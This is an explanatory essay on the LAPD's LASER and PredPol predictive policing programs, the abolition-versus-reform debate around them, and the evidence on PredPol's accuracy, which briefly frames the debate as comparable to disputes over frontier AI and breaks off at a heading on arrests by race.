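# Abolition and reform in the fight over predictive policing, and the comparison with frontier AI

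## Predictive policing and the two Los Angeles programs

Predictive policing uses past data to rank places or people by expected crime, so that police can direct their attention accordingly. The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) adopted two such programs in 2011, Operation LASER and PredPol, which drew two very different demands before the department dropped them. The Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, in its *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), recommended reforms, including written selection rules, a way for people on police lists to appeal, and independent evaluation. *LAPD Must Rescind Predictive Policing programs PredPol and Operation LASER Immediately!*, an online MoveOn petition, called for the "immediate dismantlement and rescinding" of both.

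The debate over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, appears to be split in a similar way. Some people want to stop its development, while others work on alignment, the technical work of making an AI system pursue the goals and keep to the limits its developers intend.

### Places and people

Predictive policing grew out of the spread of digital records in the 1990s. Police departments such as New York's began searching crime and arrest data for "hot spots" and sending extra officers there (The Markup, 2021). Forecasting software added predictions about crime in the near future.

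Place-based prediction forecasts where crime will occur. Person-based prediction lists or scores the people police expect to commit crimes, and sometimes likely victims too. Chicago's Strategic Subject List, for example, ranked residents by their risk of committing or suffering gun violence. A forecast for a street corner lapses at the end of a shift and affects whoever happens to be there, whereas officers can use the names and addresses from a list to visit people at home.

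Place-based software also needs no data about individuals, and PredPol's makers cited this in their defence. The company told critics that leaving race out of the data "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations" found in other models. Critics answered that because the software relied on past crime records, it would still send officers back to the neighborhoods of color they already patrolled.

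An officer could receive forecasts about both places and people on one sheet of paper. WOSU (2018), a public radio station, carried a report on an LAPD officer whose "mission sheet" directed her to certain places and gave her the names and mug shots of "chronic offenders".

### Who was involved

The LAPD largely created LASER itself, designing it with Justice & Security Strategies, a research firm led by Craig Uchida. The department paid for it mainly with two federal grants totaling about $900,000. Palantir, a data-mining company, supplied the platform analysts used to search police records.

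PredPol is the name of both a company and its software. Jeff Brantingham, an anthropologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, and George Mohler, a mathematician, founded the company, which later became Geolitica. The company had close ties to its customer, the LAPD. Sean Malinowski, an LAPD officer, co-authored *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015), which reported on trials of the method in three Los Angeles police divisions. In 2019 the department was still getting the software free.

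The civilian Board of Police Commissioners oversees the LAPD, and its inspector general, then Mark P. Smith, conducts reviews for it. In July 2018 the commission held a special hearing on data-driven policing. The notice from the Los Angeles Police Department (2018) listed speakers from the inspector general's office, the department, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition and the American Civil Liberties Union of Southern California. Three weeks later the commissioners told the inspector general to review both programs. The MoveOn petitioners wanted both an audit to expose human rights violations and an end to the programs.

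The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition led the campaign to end the two programs. It formed in 2011 to fight Suspicious Activity Reporting, under which, according to the group's *Organizing against and exposing LAPD’s use of data to criminalize communities*, local police open secret files on people for acts as ordinary as taking photographs in public. The group is based in Skid Row, a poor and heavily policed part of downtown with many homeless residents. Ending the two programs was part of a much larger aim, which the group's home page, *Building community power TO ABOLISH the police state*, gives as "abolition of the police state." The page also writes of abolishing police surveillance. The summary of the group's 2018 report in Community Resource Hub's *Before the Bullet Hits the Body* (2018) extends the aim to abolishing policing itself.

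The coalition does not look to courts or ordinances for remedies, according to *Stop LAPD Spying Coalition*, a profile from the London School of Economics. However, it sued the department for records in early 2018 and through that suit obtained the department's latest instructions for scoring people.

### LASER's list of "chronic offenders"

LASER stands for Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration. Its designers compared it to laser surgery: police would diagnose a neighborhood, then remove its violent repeat offenders with as little harm as possible to everyone else. The LAPD started the program in its Newton area in September 2011 and by 2018 had extended it to 16 of the city's 21 police areas.

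Each day analysts read arrest reports, crime reports and field interview cards, the short records that officers fill in after stopping and questioning someone, whether or not they make an arrest. When a record suggested violence or a gun, the analyst did a "work-up" of the person, searching several databases for his history and then adding up points. *The Los Angeles Smart Policing Initiative*, written by the pilot's designers for the Bureau of Justice Assistance, the federal agency that funded it, describes the original point scheme. The Los Angeles Police Department's *Chronic Offenders* (2017), the checklist that the coalition obtained, gives the revised scheme.

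| Item | Points from 2011 | Points from October 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Gang membership | 5 | 5 |
| Parole or probation | 5 | 5 |
| Guns | 5 for any prior arrest with a handgun | 5 for each incident involving a gun in the last two years |
| Violent crime | 5 for any violent crime on the person's record | 5 for each violent-crime arrest in the last two years |
| "Quality" police contacts | 1 for each in the last two years | 1 for each in the last two years |

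The 12 people with the most points made up the area's list, and from 2017 analysts also named five to ten back-ups. Once the area's commanding officer had approved the names, there was supposed to be a Chronic Offender Bulletin for each person, a sheet with his photograph, address, date of birth, vehicles, gang affiliation, arrests and latest police contacts. Officers saw the bulletins at roll call and on the computers in their cars. The City Attorney's office had approved wording for the template to warn that the person was not wanted and that the bulletin alone gave no grounds to detain or arrest him.

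Commanders then assigned each name to a unit. Officers in that unit could send the person a letter to let him know the police were watching, visit his home, look for outstanding warrants or check that he was following the terms of his parole. Under the 2017 checklist, patrol officers were also to learn three or four names at roll call. If they saw one of these people, they "may stop them, do a field interview, and let them go".

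Every week staff reviewed the list and replaced anyone who had gone into custody with a back-up. This design kept at least 12 people in each area listed as chronic offenders, whether or not the twelfth-ranked resident was dangerous. Twelve names in each of 16 areas would make 192 people across the city. When the department suspended the database in August 2018, it held 234 active names and 403 inactive ones.

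Police ran the program more loosely than its written design specified. Staff of the Office of the Inspector General visited eight areas and found that five took names informally from officers in the field and two did not use the points.

### How a stop could raise a score

Under the 2011 rules, a hypothetical 26-year-old man would score 18 points. He gets 5 because police records list him as a gang member, 5 because he is on probation, and 5 because officers arrested him with a handgun four years ago. He gets 3 more for three "quality" contacts with officers in the last two years, and 0 for violent crime because he has none on his record. The twelfth and last person on the list for his area has 20 points, so he is not on it.

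Over the summer, officers on his street stop him three times, fill in a card each time and let him go. If those cards count, he has 21 points and is on the list. Officers now carry his photograph and have a reason to look for him. Four more stops bring him to 25 points, though nobody has accused him of a new crime.

Figures from the Newton pilot suggest that such contacts contributed heavily to the highest scores. The four fixed items in the 2011 scheme totaled at most 20 points. The highest scorer in Newton had 31, so at least 11 points must have come from police contacts. Each of the top ten had more than 25, which required at least six contacts.

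How easily a stop could add a point depends on the word "quality", which the department's documents left undefined. LAPD personnel told the inspector general's staff that it covered only field interview cards describing an incident that involved a gun. On that reading, the invented man's seven uneventful stops add no points. The checklist contains no such limit, only the note "Primarily FIs" (field interviews) beside the one-point rule. The Appeal's *The LAPD Has a New Surveillance Formula, Powered by Palantir* used the wider reading. It described a real work-up of a man whom officers had stopped twice in a day on four occasions within six weeks, and it counted all eight stops as points. The inspector general's figures make it doubtful that the department followed the narrow reading in practice. Several people in the database had between 20 and 45 recorded contacts, and it is hard to see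 how one person could be involved in 45 gun incidents in two years and remain free for officers to stop and interview.

Removal from the list also depended on police stops. "If they don't get stopped, they stop being on the list," LAPD deputy chief Dennis Kato told The Intercept (2018), conceding that the system was not ideal. Officers had instructions to look out for the same people who had to avoid being stopped to get off the list, and the department did not notify anyone it removed.

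The Appeal calls the 2017 formula more expansive, and it was for someone with recent arrests. If police arrested the invented man for armed robbery, the revised checklist, read literally, would give him five points for the violent-crime arrest and another five for the gun. A second such arrest would add ten more. Under the 2011 rules it would have added nothing, since each item counted once. But the revision was milder for someone with an old record. The invented man's handgun arrest from four years ago no longer counts, so his starting score falls from 18 to 13. Neither version specified how analysts should treat an arrest that prosecutors had rejected or that had ended without a conviction.

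Gang membership also depended on police judgment, and the department's documents set no standard for it. A false gang label counted as much as five stops in LASER's scoring. After LASER had ended, the Los Angeles Times reported in *LAPD’s data-driven culture under scrutiny amid scandal over fake gang identifications* (January 2020) on the fallout from officers falsely labelling people as gang members.

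### Zones, anchor points and Palantir

The place-based half of LASER used fixed zones. Analysts plotted violent and gun-related crime on a heat map and drew a box around the densest clusters, favoring busy commercial streets. The area's commanding officer could accept, reject or resize the box. Each LASER Zone stayed in place for at least nine months, and the city had 40 in December 2018. In Newton, where analysts worked from six years of data, four of the first five zones were business corridors along major avenues.

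Within the zones, officers picked out "anchor points", locations they connected with nearby crime, using their own experience of the area and no formula. Most anchor points were shops and other businesses, with some parks and a few homeless encampments. The department's materials mention eviction and changes to a business's permits as possible responses, but the recorded activity was mostly patrols and foot beats, with some visits to owners and managers.

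Patrol officers were to spend time in the zones when they had no radio calls to answer. The department called this time "dosage" and measured it mainly with location devices in police cars. It also counted the time that empty police cars were parked there, on the theory that even the sight of one deters crime.

Both halves of the program used Palantir's platform. Analysts could search crime reports, arrests, field interviews and license-plate readings in one place, and commanders could compare the hours that officers spent in a zone with the crimes recorded there. Analysts, not the software, picked the people. A Palantir spokesperson told The Appeal that selection was "a human-driven process", and the checklist supports her account, since an analyst chose which cards to pursue, looked up each item and added up the total. Palantir let analysts produce more bulletins by cutting the time for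 each from about an hour to three to five minutes. Before that, by Uchida's account, analysts in the pilot neighborhood could not keep up with officers who were stopping around 100 people a day.

### What PredPol took in and put out

PredPol predicted where crime was likely and kept no list of people. By 2019 the software used only the type, place and time of each crime, taken from ten years of the city's records. Mohler and colleagues had used a single year of data in their trials. The method, which the founders adapted from models of earthquake aftershocks, treats a recent crime as a sign that another may soon follow nearby. Each day the software produced maps for two 12-hour periods that marked the places at highest risk with red boxes. The LAPD first used it in the Foothill area in 2011 and later made it available across the city. At the time of the inspector general's review, the department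 used it only for car theft and for theft or burglary from cars.

Each box measured 500 feet by 500 feet, or 250,000 square feet, a little under six acres. In the inspector general's review, each one "represents a 500 square foot area", which understates the area by a factor of 500. The Markup found the 500-by-500-foot size in the company's own prediction reports, including those for Los Angeles, and the company advertised it in *PredPol* (2015), a product notice for police buyers. Mohler and colleagues used squares of nearly the same size, 150 by 150 meters, to match a city block in Foothill.

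Between calls, officers had "missions" to go to a box and be visible there. Resist's *LAPD Officials Defend Predictive Policing as Activists Call for its End* (2018) describes officers who drive through a box on the way to another job, or who remind drivers there to keep valuables out of parked cars. About three-quarters of the visits that the inspector general's staff counted for January 2019 lasted under a minute. The LAPD's Pacific Division also asked residents to walk their dogs or exercise inside the day's boxes.

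A red box marked where the software predicted that police would record crime, and police records are incomplete. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) says the software predicts where incidents "will be reported or discovered". The gap between recorded and actual crime is probably modest for car theft, because owners have good reason to report it and the police hear of it wherever they are patrolling. Field interview cards depend more on where officers patrol, because an officer has to stop someone to produce one.

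## What counts as abolition and what counts as reform

A critic of LASER's use of field interview cards could have asked the department to stop counting the cards in its scores, scrap the list of chronic offenders, stop keeping files on people it had not accused of a crime, or disband. The first demand is for reform, a change meant to make a practice fairer, more accurate or more accountable while it continues. The other three are for abolition, the aim of ending a practice or institution, though what they would end ranges from a single list to the whole department.

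### A tool, police surveillance or policing itself

A person can want to end a single predictive policing tool without being an abolitionist. The LAPD itself dropped LASER and PredPol. A police chief may decide that a program does not work or is not worth the bad publicity. A civil liberties lawyer may oppose the software and still want a well-run police force.

Abolishing police surveillance goes further. It would end the use of license-plate readers, Suspicious Activity Reporting and field interview cards, whether or not the police used the data to calculate a score. Someone could support that and still want officers to answer emergency calls and investigate reported burglaries.

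The organizers Mariame Kaba and Andrea Ritchie want to abolish policing itself. In The Nation's *Why We Don’t Say “Reform the Police”* (2022), an excerpt from their book *No More Police*, they argue that police "exist to enforce existing relations of power and property" and that reforms do not change this purpose. They want public money to go to community needs and to other ways of keeping people safe. In their view, making PredPol's red boxes more accurate would only help the police do a job they should not be doing.

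Anyone who wants to abolish the police also wants to abolish police software, but a person can oppose the software and still want police. The MoveOn petition could therefore attract people who agreed only about the software. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition had all three aims.

### Bans, moratoriums, cancelled contracts and refusals to build

People who agree on what to stop can still disagree on how to stop it. One way is a permanent ban, a law or rule that forbids a practice and has no end date. It applies to every supplier, so a department cannot avoid it by switching suppliers. It stays in force unless a later council or legislature votes to repeal it.

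A moratorium is a halt that ends on a set date or when stated conditions are met. Reformers and abolitionists can support the same moratorium, reformers to allow time for fixing problems and abolitionists in the hope that the problems are never fixed. The outcome depends largely on who decides whether the conditions have been met.

Cancelling a contract ends one purchase, but the department can still buy a similar product or write its own. Little of LASER depended on a contract. Without Palantir's platform, analysts would have worked more slowly but still had the cards, the point system and the list.

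A refusal to build comes earlier, when engineers or companies who could make a tool choose not to, and it binds only them. *Data Science as Political Action* (Green 2018, later revised) argues that data scientists cannot stay neutral by leaving politics to others, because choosing to develop a predictive policing algorithm is already a political choice. Green wants them to compare a proposed tool with other ways of dealing with the problem, including ways that involve no technology, but he does not ask them to give up data science.

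### Gorz and the non-reformist reform

Few abolitionists expect to get everything at once, so they need a way to decide which partial changes to fight for. Many use a distinction from André Gorz, a French Austrian philosopher who wrote about capitalism rather than police. His *Strategy for Labor* came out in French in 1964 and in English in 1967, according to Democracy Uprising's *André Gorz and the Path Between Reform and Revolution* (2021).

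Gorz wanted workers to take over the means of production. Akbar explains in *Non-Reformist Reforms and Struggles over Life, Death, and Democracy* (2023) that Gorz did not think capitalism would collapse by itself or that workers would spontaneously overthrow it. He therefore looked for everyday demands that workers could win under capitalism and that would bring socialism closer.

In the passages that Green quotes, Gorz describes a reformist reform as one that limits its aims to "the criteria of rationality and practicability of a given system". Its supporters ask what the existing institution could reasonably do better. Supporters of a non-reformist reform begin with "what should be made possible in terms of human needs and demands" and work back from there. Gorz adds that the people who demand a non-reformist reform must carry it out or control it themselves, which requires new centers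 of democratic power.

LASER's secret list illustrates the difference. The LAPD could have added the appeals process that the inspector general recommended and still kept the list, along with the authority to decide who belonged on it. Giving residents of the targeted neighborhoods a binding vote on whether the police could keep any such list would also have been a partial change that left the LAPD in place, but it would have moved that decision from the department to the residents. Abolitionists now call a reform "non-reformist" when they choose it because it shrinks the institution's power or moves power to those subject to it.

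Akbar quotes Thomas Mathiesen, who worked for prison abolition in Scandinavia in the 1960s and 1970s, on the dilemma that reforms pose for abolitionists. Mathiesen wrote that working for reforms risks the "corruption or quenching" of the long-term goal, while renouncing them can be "paralysing to action". He also thought that reforms could win over the people they were supposed to help, because a reform gives them hope and they may come to defend the system that offered it.

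The geographer Ruth Wilson Gilmore later brought Gorz's term into the American movement against prisons. For her, non-reformist reforms are changes that in the end "unravel rather than widen the net of social control through criminalization". By that standard, a version of LASER that made fewer mistakes but listed more people would be a step backward. Kaba and Ritchie apply a similar rule to the police, accepting incremental changes that reduce their money, powers or reach, such as smaller budgets and fewer criminal laws.

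All of them fear co-optation, in which an institution absorbs a criticism while keeping or expanding its power. Akbar's example is the George Floyd Justice in Policing Act, which the House of Representatives passed in June 2020 during the protests over Floyd's murder by a Minneapolis police officer. The bill would have banned choke holds and created a national registry of police misconduct. It would also have committed hundreds of millions of dollars to the police. Akbar offers a critical reading in which the Democrats knew the bill would fail and meant it to slow the protests and protect the legitimacy of the police. The bill did die in the Senate, but Akbar also notes that police unions opposed it, which is hard to reconcile with the view that such bills simply serve the police.

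### Four questions for a police reform

Gorz's distinction is hard to use in a meeting about a particular proposal. Critical Resistance, a prison abolitionist organization, has turned it into something closer to a checklist. In a 2014 talk that Akbar quotes in *An Abolitionist Horizon for (Police) Reform*, the group's cofounder Rachel Herzing described how its thinking had changed: "We used to think that if we improved policing we could escape its violence."

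In a chart called *Reformist reforms vs. abolitionist steps in policing*, Critical Resistance (2022) asks four questions of each proposal:

- Does it reduce funding to police?
- Does it challenge the notion that police increase safety?
- Does it reduce the tools, tactics and technology police have at their disposal?
- Does it reduce the scale of policing?

Body cameras fail all four tests. They increase police budgets. They give police another device, which can also record the public. Their supporters promote them as a way to hold police accountable, which supports the idea that policing "done right" keeps people safe. And they do not reduce the scale of policing, since officers can switch them off and the footage often does not have the effect residents hoped for.

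Independent Media Institute's *Oh Look, Police Reforms Didn’t Work* (2023), an opinion column, cites a six-month investigation by The New York Times and ProPublica that found the cameras had done little to stop police killings. The verdict on the chart would be much the same if the investigation had found the opposite, because none of the four questions is about whether a reform reduces killings. A camera program that saved lives would still add to the police budget, give the police another tool and improve their reputation.

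The chart does not cover bias audits, such as a city requirement that an outside auditor check whether a forecasting tool sends officers disproportionately to Black or Latino neighborhoods. The closest comparison is with civilian oversight boards, which Critical Resistance rejects. The group says that boards sometimes raise police spending and never cut it, and that they treat abuse as exceptional when it is part of daily policing. Some board members develop a stake in the institution they oversee. Campaigners have asked for boards that can take tools away from police, but according to the chart, no board has had that much power in more than 50 years of organizing.

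Judged by these questions, a mandatory audit is a reformist reform for similar reasons. It saves no money, because somebody has to pay the auditor. A tool that passes stays in use, and the developer of one that fails can adjust it and try again. The number of officers and stops need not change. A pass also gives the department a certificate of fairness to show its critics. Green likewise argues that even a criminal justice risk assessment that met every standard of accuracy and fairness could lend legitimacy to an unjust practice and get in the way of larger changes.

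### The 2020 facial recognition bill

A moratorium is harder to classify as abolition or reform. In June 2020 Senators Ed Markey and Jeff Merkley introduced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act. It would have stopped federal agencies from using facial recognition and withheld certain federal grants from state and local police who did not accept similar limits. The halt would have lasted until Congress passed a law authorizing particular uses. That law had to include auditing requirements, protections for privacy and due process, and minimum accuracy rates broken down by gender, skin color and age. Congress did not pass the bill.

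The bill does well on tools, because it would have taken one away from police for as long as the halt lasted. It does little on funding, since a department could keep its grants by giving up the technology. It would not have reduced the scale of policing, because officers could have gone on identifying people by other means. It also fails to challenge the belief that police create safety, because its conditions for lifting the halt imply that the public should be willing to accept facial recognition once it is accurate and audited.

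The bill would therefore have taken a tool away from the police temporarily, on terms that a reformer could have written. Someone who thought no system would ever meet those terms could support the bill as effectively a permanent ban, while anyone who expected the industry to meet them within a few years would see them as specifications for the next product. As a safeguard, the bill also required Congress to vote before the technology could return, so accuracy alone would not have ended the moratorium.

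### Risk scores and cash bail

Green's main example comes from the courts. Under cash bail, defendants must pay to go free until their trial, and those who cannot pay wait in jail. Data scientists, criminal defense organizations and several politicians proposed replacing bail with risk assessments, which predict how likely a defendant is to miss court or be rearrested before trial. Courts use these predictions to decide whom to detain. Green contrasts this with ending both cash bail and pretrial detention, a reform that needs no algorithm.

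Both proposals end cash bail, but they disagree about pretrial detention. Supporters of risk scores think courts jail the wrong people and need a better way to choose, while Green's abolitionists think courts should not jail people before trial at all. A more accurate score would help courts choose, but it would not address the objection to pretrial detention itself, which is why Green says the debate has little to do with technical questions about fairness and accuracy.

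Critical Resistance's questions apply here if "pretrial detention" replaces "policing". Ending pretrial detention would cut spending on jails, take a power away from the courts, reduce the number of people held and reject the idea that jailing people before trial keeps the public safe. A risk score gives the courts a new tool, costs money to run and supports the idea that detention is acceptable as long as the right people are detained.

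The score's effect on scale is less certain. If judges used the scores to release most of the people whom bail now keeps in jail, detention would shrink a great deal, and on that question the score would count as an abolitionist step. Green doubts this will happen. Officials may apply the scores with bias, for example, and politicians may take credit for the reform while blocking a bigger one. One way to test these predictions would be to compare the number of people in jail before and after a court adopted the scores.

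Green cites two polls to show that the larger change is realistic. In one, 71% of New York voters supported ending pretrial jail for misdemeanors and non-violent felonies. In the other, 46% of voters nationwide supported ending cash bail and 24% opposed it. The results are encouraging for him, but neither poll fully covers his proposal. The New York poll left out violent felonies, and the national poll was only about cash bail, which supporters of risk scores also want to end.

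His example also shows people rejecting a tool without rejecting the institution that uses it. In July 2018 more than 100 advocacy groups called for an end to secured money bail and for the release of "most accused people" before trial, without risk assessments. The word "most" allows for some detention. In 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute, which had promoted risk assessments for years, also stopped supporting them, but it still described its goal as "equitable pretrial justice systems".

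### When an audit ends a program

The four questions apply to what a measure contains, but what people do with it sometimes matters more. The LAPD ended LASER in 2019, the year of the inspector general's review, and PredPol in 2020. An audit that fails all four questions can still help remove a police tool if it gives campaigners the evidence they need to get a program cancelled. The MoveOn petition was therefore consistent in demanding both an audit and an end to the programs.

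In *The Demand for Transparency as Non-Reformist Reform*, Ahmed discusses this problem in criminal courts. Putting a stenographer in every grand jury would require more spending on the courts, which counts against the demand under the usual criteria. Yet without a transcript, a defendant may never find out that a witness has changed his story. Ahmed also describes HEARD, an abolitionist group that wants courtrooms to provide interpreters for deaf defendants. She argues that such a demand can be non-reformist when it helps people resist the institution and organize against it, and reformist when an accessible courtroom is the only aim.

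Her own experience suggests that good intentions are not enough. She helped start a program in New York that sent volunteers to watch court proceedings. The organizers hoped that judges and prosecutors would behave differently when watched and that the volunteers would become more radical. The volunteers did become politicized, but they tired of watching when no specific campaign could use what they saw, and the court staff got used to them.

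The same could happen with an audit of police software. Campaigners may demand one to expose a program, and the department may publish the results as proof that it has nothing to hide. The campaigners are more likely to succeed if the audit comes with a power to stop the program, or if they already have a campaign that can use the findings. But a requirement with the same wording could end the program in one city and protect it in another.

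### Disputes over the distinction

Cases like this have led people to doubt whether the distinction is usable. Morgan, in *Abolition in the Interstices*, says that many activists treat non-reformist reform as "a kind of litmus test", although the concept leaves open which campaigns pass. A harsher critic could say that it works only in hindsight. Gilmore's definition is open to this criticism because it depends on what a change does "at the end of the day", and campaigners have to choose before they know the outcome. In 2020, for example, nobody could have known whether the facial recognition bill would become a ban or a pause for repairs, because a future Congress would decide. The label has also spread well beyond prisons and police. Democracy Uprising's *Making Our Demands Both Practical and Visionary* mentions its use to defend the Green New Deal and Medicare for All.

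Critics also complain that abolitionists use the distinction to dismiss people who are broadly on their side. In 2020 Campaign Zero, a group of young Black activists, promoted eight rules on the use of force under the name #8CantWait and claimed the rules would cut police killings by 72%. A rival campaign, 8 to Abolition, called this "dangerous and irresponsible". Kaba and Ritchie say the 72% figure rested on contested data, and point out that Minneapolis had already adopted at least half of the rules when one of its officers killed Floyd.

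The Minneapolis case shows that the rules do not prevent every killing, but it is weak evidence against the claim that they prevent many. Testing that claim would require comparing killings across departments or over time. Kaba and Ritchie's stronger argument is that the eight rules let politicians look as if they supported change without touching police budgets. That could be true even if the rules saved some lives, and an activist who cared most about those lives could reasonably have backed Campaign Zero.

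Abolitionists who defend the distinction tend to claim less for it than the critics suppose. When law students ask Ahmed why they cannot make courts fairer now and dismantle them later, she answers that movements have limited time and energy and that the concept forces them to set priorities. She also warns against applying it dogmatically. Gamal, in *What Does Critical Race Theory Teach Us About Non-Reformist Reforms?*, likewise rejects the search for a "self-evident formula". Stahly-Butts and Akbar (2022), in *Reforms for Radicals*, use five conditions where Critical Resistance has four questions. A radical reform should:

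- shrink the system doing harm
- rely on different forms of political and economic organization
- shift power to the people affected
- repair past harm
- improve those people's material conditions, or at least not worsen them

They accept that few reforms will meet all five and that any reform may be co-opted.

This reply is sensible, but it makes the distinction much less useful. If the answer depends on the campaign around a measure, and most measures pass only in part, then calling someone else's proposal "reformist" settles little. The distinction is most reliable at the extremes. We can tell in advance that a new camera contract adds to what the police have and that a smaller police budget reduces it.

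Morgan goes further and argues that abolitionists will sometimes have to support measures they know to be reformist. A lawsuit to get medical care for prisoners leaves the prison as it was, but prisoners may die without that care. Staying out of an election for district attorney may put a harsher prosecutor in office. By the same reasoning, an abolitionist in 2018 could have backed a right of appeal for the people on LASER's list while demanding that the department scrap it.

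## Whether predictive policing can be made accurate and fair

Reformers point out that police have to patrol somewhere, and that crime clusters in small areas. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) cites a Seattle study in which half of the reported incidents over 14 years came from 4.5% of the city's blocks. Researchers have found that policing these hot spots can reduce crime without simply pushing it elsewhere, but it can take a lot of patrol time. In a Philadelphia experiment that Mohler and colleagues describe, areas with foot patrols had 23% fewer crimes than comparison areas, but officers walked them for 16 hours a day, five days a week. A department that can spare only an hour or two has to choose carefully where to patrol.

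Without software, officers and analysts decide where to patrol from habit, recent crime maps and their own ideas about certain neighborhoods, and outsiders can rarely check their reasoning. Forecasting software leaves a record of its predictions that an auditor can compare with the crimes that followed. The auditor can also count which neighborhoods get the most patrols and ask for changes. Cutting patrols in a poor neighborhood for the sake of equality may not help residents whose cars keep getting stolen. A reformer can therefore hope for software that directs patrols better than people do, prevents some crime and spreads the burdens of policing more fairly.

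### How PredPol calculates risk

Mohler and colleagues calculated an expected rate of crime for each square on the map:

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The sum (Σ) runs over every earlier crime in the square. The symbols mean:

- λₙ(t): the expected rate of crime in square n at time t, for example in crimes per day
- μₙ: the square's background rate, which stays constant and reflects its long-term level of crime
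- tᵢ: the time of an earlier crime in the square
- θ: the average number of further crimes that each crime directly triggers
- ω: the speed at which the extra risk fades
- e: the mathematical constant 2.718…, which makes the extra risk fade by the same proportion each day

Statisticians call such a process self-exciting, because each event temporarily raises the chance of another. If a square has a background rate of 0.02 crimes a day (one every 50 days), θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day, then a burglary immediately adds 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, which doubles the rate to 0.04. A week later, half of the increase is gone and the rate is about 0.03. If there are no more crimes, the rate gradually returns to 0.02. In this published version, a burglary raises the rate only in its own square, even if it happens right next to the boundary.

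Police records do not show which crimes were triggered by earlier ones. The software starts with a guess at μ, θ and ω, and uses it to calculate the probability that each crime came from the background or from a particular earlier crime. It uses those probabilities to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. It then ranks the squares and puts the top 20 on the officers' map.

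The background rate seems to have mattered a lot. In the LAPD's Southwest area, 97% of the algorithm's squares reappeared the next day and 62% were still on the map after 30 days. For the human analyst, the figures were 27% and 3%. Officers using the algorithm therefore received something closer to a slowly changing list of high-crime blocks than a daily alert. A department might have done about as well with a plain map of the past year's crimes, but the trial did not test this. Mohler and colleagues compared the software with maps of the last three and seven days, though they cite earlier studies in which statistical models also beat standard hot-spot maps.

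### The trial against crime analysts

The field trial ran in three LAPD areas, Foothill, North Hollywood and Southwest, between November 2011 and January 2013, and covered 510 days. Each day the algorithm and a crime analyst separately chose 20 squares for each shift. A random draw then decided which map the officers got. The maps looked the same, and neither officers nor their commanders knew there were two kinds.

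Patrols may deter crime in a square and so make an accurate forecast look wrong. The researchers therefore also measured the accuracy of maps that officers had not received, in Southwest and in two districts of the Kent police in England.

| Area | Share of crimes inside the algorithm's squares | Share inside the analyst's squares |
|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% |
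| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% |

The algorithm beat the analyst in all three places. In Southwest it missed more than 95% of the crimes, but the squares it chose covered only 1.3% of the area, and randomly chosen squares would have contained about 1% of the crimes.

The trial's best-known result is a 7.4% reduction in crime, relative to an estimate of crime without the patrols rather than to crime on the analysts' days. Mohler and colleagues looked at how the daily number of crimes varied with the minutes officers spent in the squares. On the algorithm's days, each extra 1,000 minutes was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, that came to 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each area, or 7.4% of the 58 they estimated would occur with no such patrols.

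The experiment assigned maps at random, but not patrol time. On busy days officers answer more calls and have less time to patrol the squares on the map, so high crime and low patrol time can go together even if patrols deter nobody. On the analysts' days, each 1,000 minutes of patrol was associated with a drop of about half a crime, which was not statistically significant. The gap between the two estimates is also smaller than its margin of error, so it could easily be due to chance.

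The random draw does allow a direct comparison of crime under the two maps, and Mohler and colleagues' totals are nearly identical. In Foothill, police recorded 346 of the targeted crimes on 62 algorithm days and 347 on 62 analyst days. In Southwest, they recorded 981 on 117 algorithm days and 986 on 117 analyst days. In North Hollywood, they recorded 8.7 a day with the algorithm and 8.9 with the analyst. These totals do not show that the software was useless, because the patrol estimates imply a gap of only about 4%, which a trial of this length could miss. But they also do not support the idea that replacing a department's analysts with PredPol would cut crime by 7.4%.

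The researchers also had an interest in the result. Mohler and Brantingham founded PredPol, and Martin Short, Andrea Bertozzi and George Tita sat on its board of advisors. The other two, Malinowski and Mark Johnson, worked for the police forces in the trial. The researchers disclosed the company ties and published the figures that let others question their headline result. The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy (CEBCP), which catalogues policing research, rates the trial "Very Rigorous" and "Effective" in *Micro Places*.

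Other tests have been less encouraging. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* mentions a pilot of PredPol in Atlanta, where crime fell by 8% and 9% in two zones and rose elsewhere, but this was a before-and-after comparison without random assignment. *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment*, by Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood for the research organization RAND, tested a different forecasting model in Shreveport, Louisiana, and found no reduction in property crime compared with ordinary hot-spot policing, though the trial was small and some districts did not follow the plan. In a randomized trial in Philadelphia (Ratcliffe 2020), patrols in marked cars reduced property crime in the forecast areas, but the areas were so small and had so few crimes that statistical significance was hard to reach.

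### Accuracy in Plainfield

The Markup independently checked PredPol using records from Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people. Its reporters compared 23,631 forecasts from February to December 2018 with crimes reported to the police. They left out 129 boxes that officers had visited, in case the visits had deterred crime, and slightly enlarged the others so that any error would favor the software. A forecast counted as correct if police recorded a crime of the predicted type in the box during the predicted shift.

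The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) reported that fewer than 100 forecasts were correct, which is less than half a percent. The rate was 0.6% for robbery and aggravated assault and 0.1% for burglary. These results only partly justify the headline, because the software marked 80 boxes a day in a city that had little more than one crime a day of the types it forecast. Even if every such crime had fallen inside a box, only about 1.4% of the boxes would have been correct, or slightly more where boxes overlapped. By the same measure, the algorithm's squares in Southwest Los Angeles, which had beaten the analyst's by two to one, were correct about 1% of the time.

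A better measure is the share of crimes that fell inside the boxes, which in Plainfield was 34 out of 336, or 10%. Whether that is good depends on how much of the city the boxes covered, and The Markup did not calculate how many crimes would have fallen inside random boxes.

The low rate matters to an officer deciding how to spend a shift. Fewer than one box in 200 had a matching crime during a shift of more than 11 hours, and an officer who visited one of those boxes for 20 minutes would usually miss the crime. Police in Elgin, Illinois, told their chief that they could make similar predictions from experience. In Plainfield, Captain David Guarino doubted that his department had used the software much, "if at all", and officials said that the 129 visits were coincidences. Plainfield therefore provides little evidence about whether patrols in the boxes would have prevented crime.

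### Arrests by race

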